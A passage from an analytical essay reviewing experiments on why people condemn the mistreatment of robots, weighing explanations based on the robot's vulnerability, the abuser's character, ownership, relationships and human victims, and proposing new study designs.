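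The same engineers get hit in both versions, so their fragility can't explain the difference unless viewers thought a metal fist would do more damage. The vulnerability of the one hitting back may matter more. A man who has been kicked and shot at has good reason to defend himself, while a robot that feels nothing has less to defend. If viewers reasoned this way, they saw the robot as harder to hurt. The vulnerability hypothesis would then make it even more surprising that they condemned the robot's abuse about as much as the man's.

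Other explanations don't involve vulnerability. Bartneck and Keijsers suggest that people may expect robots to respond more rationally than humans, or may find a violent robot threatening because films have taught them to fear robot uprisings. They also suggest that people may want to protect robots from harm without granting them a right of self-defense, much as they do with animals. In an earlier study they cite, slightly more than half of 15-year-olds thought it was wrong to hurt a robot called Robovie by locking it away or eventually crushing it, but fewer than one in ten thought it was wrong to own and sell it.

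### Asking people how to wrong a robot

In *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, Jaime Banks asked 442 Americans to write short stories about how a human might treat a robot called Ray. Participants first watched Ray introduce itself. Ray looked like a human, a six-legged spider or a one-eyed machine, depending on the participant's group. The prompts covered 12 moral themes: six virtues from moral foundations theory and its extensions, such as care and loyalty, and the six corresponding wrongs. Each participant wrote about three themes.

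Most of the wrongs in these stories are done to the robot, Ray. People smash it, mock it, lock it in a room, give away its secrets or abandon it after promising to come back. Physical attacks were the most common response to the prompt about harm, with 131 mentions, and deliberate injuries were the most common response to the prompt about degradation, with 68. Together they make up only about a fifth of the mentions that Banks grouped into themes of wrongdoing. Many of the others involve exclusion, deception or confinement. These wrongs suggest that Ray has something to lose or lacks the power to protect itself, whether or not it feels pain.

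Some stories also suggest a human victim. In one, someone takes parts off Ray and sells them for scrap, which would normally be theft from Ray's owner. Another participant described unfair treatment as violating Ray's warranty. Banks compares this to violating a human's right to healthcare, but a warranty usually protects the buyer.

Other examples focus more on the culprit. In one, someone films a vehicle smashing Ray to bits and posts the video online. In another, someone tries to make Ray swear or say racist things for a laugh. A reader could find both people contemptible without thinking that Ray minded.

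The stories can't show how many people believe a robot can be wronged. In the prompt about harm, Banks told participants to imagine harsh treatment that disregarded Ray's "physical, mental or emotional well-being", which presupposes that Ray has some. Banks also left out responses that rejected a prompt's premise entirely, so if a participant wrote only that Ray is a machine and can't be oppressed, that response would not have counted.

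Banks concludes that moral standing depends largely on whether people uphold or blur the boundary between humans and machines. People often treated Ray well by bringing it into human society and badly by reducing it to an object. In some stories, the person who mistreats Ray doesn't mean to hurt it, because he doesn't think it can be hurt. The wrong is in how he regards Ray, which is hard to describe as a response to vulnerability unless the word has a sixth meaning, being easy to disregard.

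How people act when they see robot abuse may be more informative than the stories they write on request. Banks cites a 2020 paper by Connolly and colleagues reporting an experiment in which people were more likely to intervene in the abuse of a robot when other robots nearby expressed sadness about it. This sadness could have made the abused robot seem easier to hurt, but it could also have made the onlooking robots seem like victims, or shown the human bystanders that someone expected them to step in.

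### Torn-off legs and laughing bullies

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, combined ratings with open questions. They showed each of 201 people one of three online videos, about 35 seconds long. In one, a person breaks the legs off a robot spider one by one. In another, people kick and push a two-legged robot until it falls over. In the third, people hit, shove and taunt a humanoid robot made by Unitree. *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, released three months later, adds an analysis of the participants' moral values. The ages, genders and ratings of humanlikeness match, so the two papers almost certainly describe the same people and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

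| Robot | Humanlikeness | Anger | Guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 2.01 | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Two-legged robot | 2.52 | 4.19 | 3.46 |
| Humanoid | 2.76 | 4.12 | 3.15 |

Both of the more humanlike robots aroused about 0.6 standard deviations more anger than the spider. The two-legged robot also aroused more guilt than the spider. Yang and colleagues say the humanoid did too, but the difference they report wasn't statistically significant (95% interval −0.13 to 1.04). Participants also found the two-legged robot eerier than the spider, but this didn't reduce their anger.

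The amount of damage alone can't explain the anger, because the spider lost its legs and aroused the least anger. Humanlikeness may not explain it either. The people in the other two videos laughed at the robots as they knocked them about, while the person with the spider took it apart methodically. Mockery could make viewers angry whatever the robot looks like. Yang and colleagues also didn't ask how easy each robot was to hurt, so it's unclear whether perceived vulnerability rose with humanlikeness.

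The researchers scored participants' moral values by subtracting the weight they gave to loyalty, authority and purity from the weight they gave to care and fairness, then split them into a high-scoring and a low-scoring half. The high scorers were more willing to be physically close to the robot (5.97 against 5.46), but *Whether We Care, How We Reason* reports no such difference in anger. The effect of the type of robot did not differ significantly between the two halves either. The paper's claim that moral values shape how people reason about robots rests on the researchers' interpretation of the written answers, for which they give few counts. Participants in both halves criticized the abusers' character.

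The written answers varied with the robot. Many people who watched the spider saw the abuse as a test of a machine. One wrote that it "can't feel any pain, so it's no big deal". Some still objected to the waste of property, and one pointed out that property law already protects robots. Others felt sorry for the spider and called their reaction irrational.

People who watched the two-legged robot more often described bullying. One wrote that someone who wants to mistreat a robot probably wants to mistreat people too. Viewers of the humanoid compared it to a defenseless child or animal, and some warned that people who get used to hurting such a robot will go on to hurt living things. However, the questionnaire asked everyone how they would react if the victim were an animal, so the question may have prompted some of these comparisons. The 2025 paper also calls the humanoid "animal-like" and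 four-legged in places, although the later paper identifies it as the Unitree G1, which has a human form.

Several participants said that it is wrong to bully something that can't fight back. This reason appeals to vulnerability as a lack of power rather than a capacity for pain. It can't be the whole explanation, because a punching bag can't fight back and people don't object when a boxer hits one. Perhaps defenselessness matters only when the victim looks like someone who might want to resist. Humanlikeness would then be part of why a robot seems vulnerable, rather than a competing explanation.

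People may also give the wrong reasons for their judgments. A man who winces when the robot falls may feel foolish saying he pities a machine, and write instead that the bullies have a bad character. Or a woman who despises the bullies may look for a victim, as dyadic completion predicts, and write that she felt bad for the robot. The answers therefore show which reasons people find acceptable to give, but only suggest which ones affected their judgment.

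### The character of the abuser

The philosopher Robert Sparrow has argued that cruelty to a robot can be wrong because of what it expresses about the abuser, even if the robot can't suffer. The psychologists Eric Luis Uhlmann, David Pizarro and Daniel Diermeier argued more generally in 2015 that people making moral judgments often assess a person's character as well as the act. On this view, people who object to someone kicking a robot are condemning the cruelty that the kick reveals.

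This would explain how people can say both that a robot feels nothing and that hurting it is a moral failing. It also fits the George experiments, in which Dr. Richardson seemed much less prosocial after stabbing the robot, whether or not the robot had emotions.

But what an act reveals about a person's character can depend on how vulnerable the target seems. People don't judge someone's character from seeing them kick a football, because nobody thinks of a ball as a victim. Kicking a robot may seem cruel only because the robot looks, at least for a moment, as if it could be hurt. Judgments of character would then be a step between perceived vulnerability and condemnation, rather than an alternative explanation.

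The two accounts make different predictions when the abuser is mistaken about the robot. Suppose readers learn that George feels nothing, but that Richardson believes he is causing George agony. If character matters, readers should condemn Richardson much more than if he knew George felt nothing. George is equally invulnerable in both stories, so perceived vulnerability can't produce the difference.

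In another pair of stories, Richardson would have good reason to believe that George feels nothing. He is right in one story, but in the other George feels everything. Richardson is equally innocent of cruelty in both, so any difference in how bad the stabbing seems would come from what readers believe about George. Researchers would have to ask readers to judge the act and Richardson separately, since a reader may excuse him for his ignorance and still think something terrible happened.

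### Whose robot it is

Some people who watched the spider mentioned property, but damage to property explains the other results less well. Viewers found it unacceptable to kick Atlas, even though the men kicking it appear to be engineers working with it, so the robot probably belongs to them or their employer.

In the George experiments, readers condemned Richardson for stabbing his own creation as well as someone else's, although they probably assumed he had the right to dispose of his own.

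Owning a robot may still affect what people think someone is allowed to do to it, which could be why payment reduced blame for assaulting a sex robot. Researchers could test this more directly by varying whether the person who destroys a robot owned, borrowed or stole it, while keeping the robot and the damage the same.

People's views about who owns an artificial agent can also change with what the agent does. *The Moral Standing of Created Agents* (2026) describes seven preregistered experiments with 2,499 participants. Most of the stories are about an inventor called Eliza, who builds a living creature called Krugon out of human body parts. In one experiment, Krugon escapes from the lab and either drowns a dog or saves it from drowning. Participants agreed more strongly that Eliza owned Krugon when it drowned the dog.

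The researchers think that people sometimes use ownership to mark who is responsible, as when a company might be said to own its toxic waste. Even when participants could answer separately whether Eliza owned Krugon and whether she was to blame, they tended to say that she owned the harmful Krugon. In the last experiment, participants' judgments of ownership didn't closely match their judgments about Eliza's rights over her creation. People who call an agent someone's property may therefore mean that the owner is responsible for it, rather than that she may do as she likes with it.

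These findings don't show that people care less about the mistreatment of an agent they regard as owned. Participants judged who owned Krugon, not how wrong it would be to hurt it, and Krugon is made of flesh rather than a robot. A further study could ask the ownership question about the robot in the Corridor Digital video, before and after it attacks the engineers. If the attack made the robot seem more like property, that might help explain why viewers judged its retaliation so harshly.

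*The Moral Standing of Created Agents* also cites earlier experiments in which people were less likely to regard a created agent as owned if it could make decisions. This suggests another explanation for people's extra moral concern for the planning sex robot and the autonomous Corion. An agent that makes its own decisions may seem to belong only to itself, so others have no right to use it, even if it feels nothing.

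### Breaking a relationship

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh hold a social-relational view, on which abusing a robot could be wrong because of the relationship between the robot and the people around it. Gunkel emphasizes how people respond when they encounter a machine. Coeckelbergh allows that a machine can have indirect moral standing, which depends on how much humans value it, for instance because someone has become attached to it.

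The experiments with AI-generated art tested both ideas. In the first, Lima and colleagues asked 140 people to price ten pictures before or after rating the mind of the AI system that had made them. On a scale from 0 to 4, people who had already seen the pictures rated the system's capacity for experience at 0.42 on average, compared with 0.25 among those who hadn't (p = .13).

In the second, 263 people rated the system's moral status, including whether it deserved protection. The researchers had shown some of them prices three times the real median, which implied that other people valued the pictures highly, and had shown others prices a third of the median. Ratings averaged 1.17 overall and didn't differ significantly between the groups.

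These results provide little evidence about broken relationships. Lima and colleagues acknowledge that pricing ten pictures is a weak form of interaction, and nobody in the experiments mistreated the system. Their most suggestive finding is that people who had to think about the system's mind first priced its pictures at $2,149 on average, compared with $3,244 among those who priced them first. Thinking about what the machine lacked may have affected how people related to its work, rather than the other way around, although the second experiment didn't find the same effect.

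Experiments with robots give mixed results on whether a relationship with a robot increases moral concern for it. Imagining repairing the robot HK-12 increased support for its moral rights, but people were not significantly less likely to switch off a chatty Nao robot than a businesslike one. A better test would have people live with a robot for a month and then watch a stranger damage either that robot or an identical one. Both robots would be equally easy to hurt, so any difference in condemnation would have to come from the relationship.

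### Human victims

Supporters of dyadic morality can reply that in several of these explanations, the observer can still see an agent harming a vulnerable patient other than the robot. When someone smashes a robot, its owner loses it, and anyone attached to it may grieve. If cruelty to robots makes people crueler, the eventual victims are children, animals or other adults.

This reply may support dyadic morality, but not the claim that people condemn robot abuse because the robot itself seems vulnerable. Two predictions also follow from it. If the owner is the victim, smashing a poor pensioner's only care robot should seem much worse than smashing one of a thousand in a company's warehouse. If the victims are people the abuser may hurt later, his act should seem less wrong once he can no longer hurt anyone.

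The explanation based on character is harder to reconcile with Schein and Gray's theory. An observer may despise a man for enjoying the robot's apparent distress without expecting him to harm anybody else. Schein and Gray could answer that such observers still sense some victim, perhaps without realizing it. But if any imagined harm to anyone is enough to fit the theory, it is hard to say what result would count against it.

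A more extreme story could help. In it, the last man alive on a remote base owns a humanoid robot that nobody else has ever met. He spends the last hour of his life beating it to pieces for fun, and no one will ever find out. The story leaves no other owner, no friend of the robot and no future victim. Researchers would randomly vary the robot's capacity for pain and ask participants how wrong the beating was and how easily the robot could be hurt.

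If people condemned the man equally whether or not the robot could feel pain, the robot's vulnerability would explain little of their condemnation, and his character would be the most likely reason for it. If they condemned him much more when the robot could feel pain, harm to the human victims could not explain the difference. Some participants would probably suspect that someone would find out, or that a robot that cowers when it is hit feels something, so the researchers would need to ask them what they had believed.
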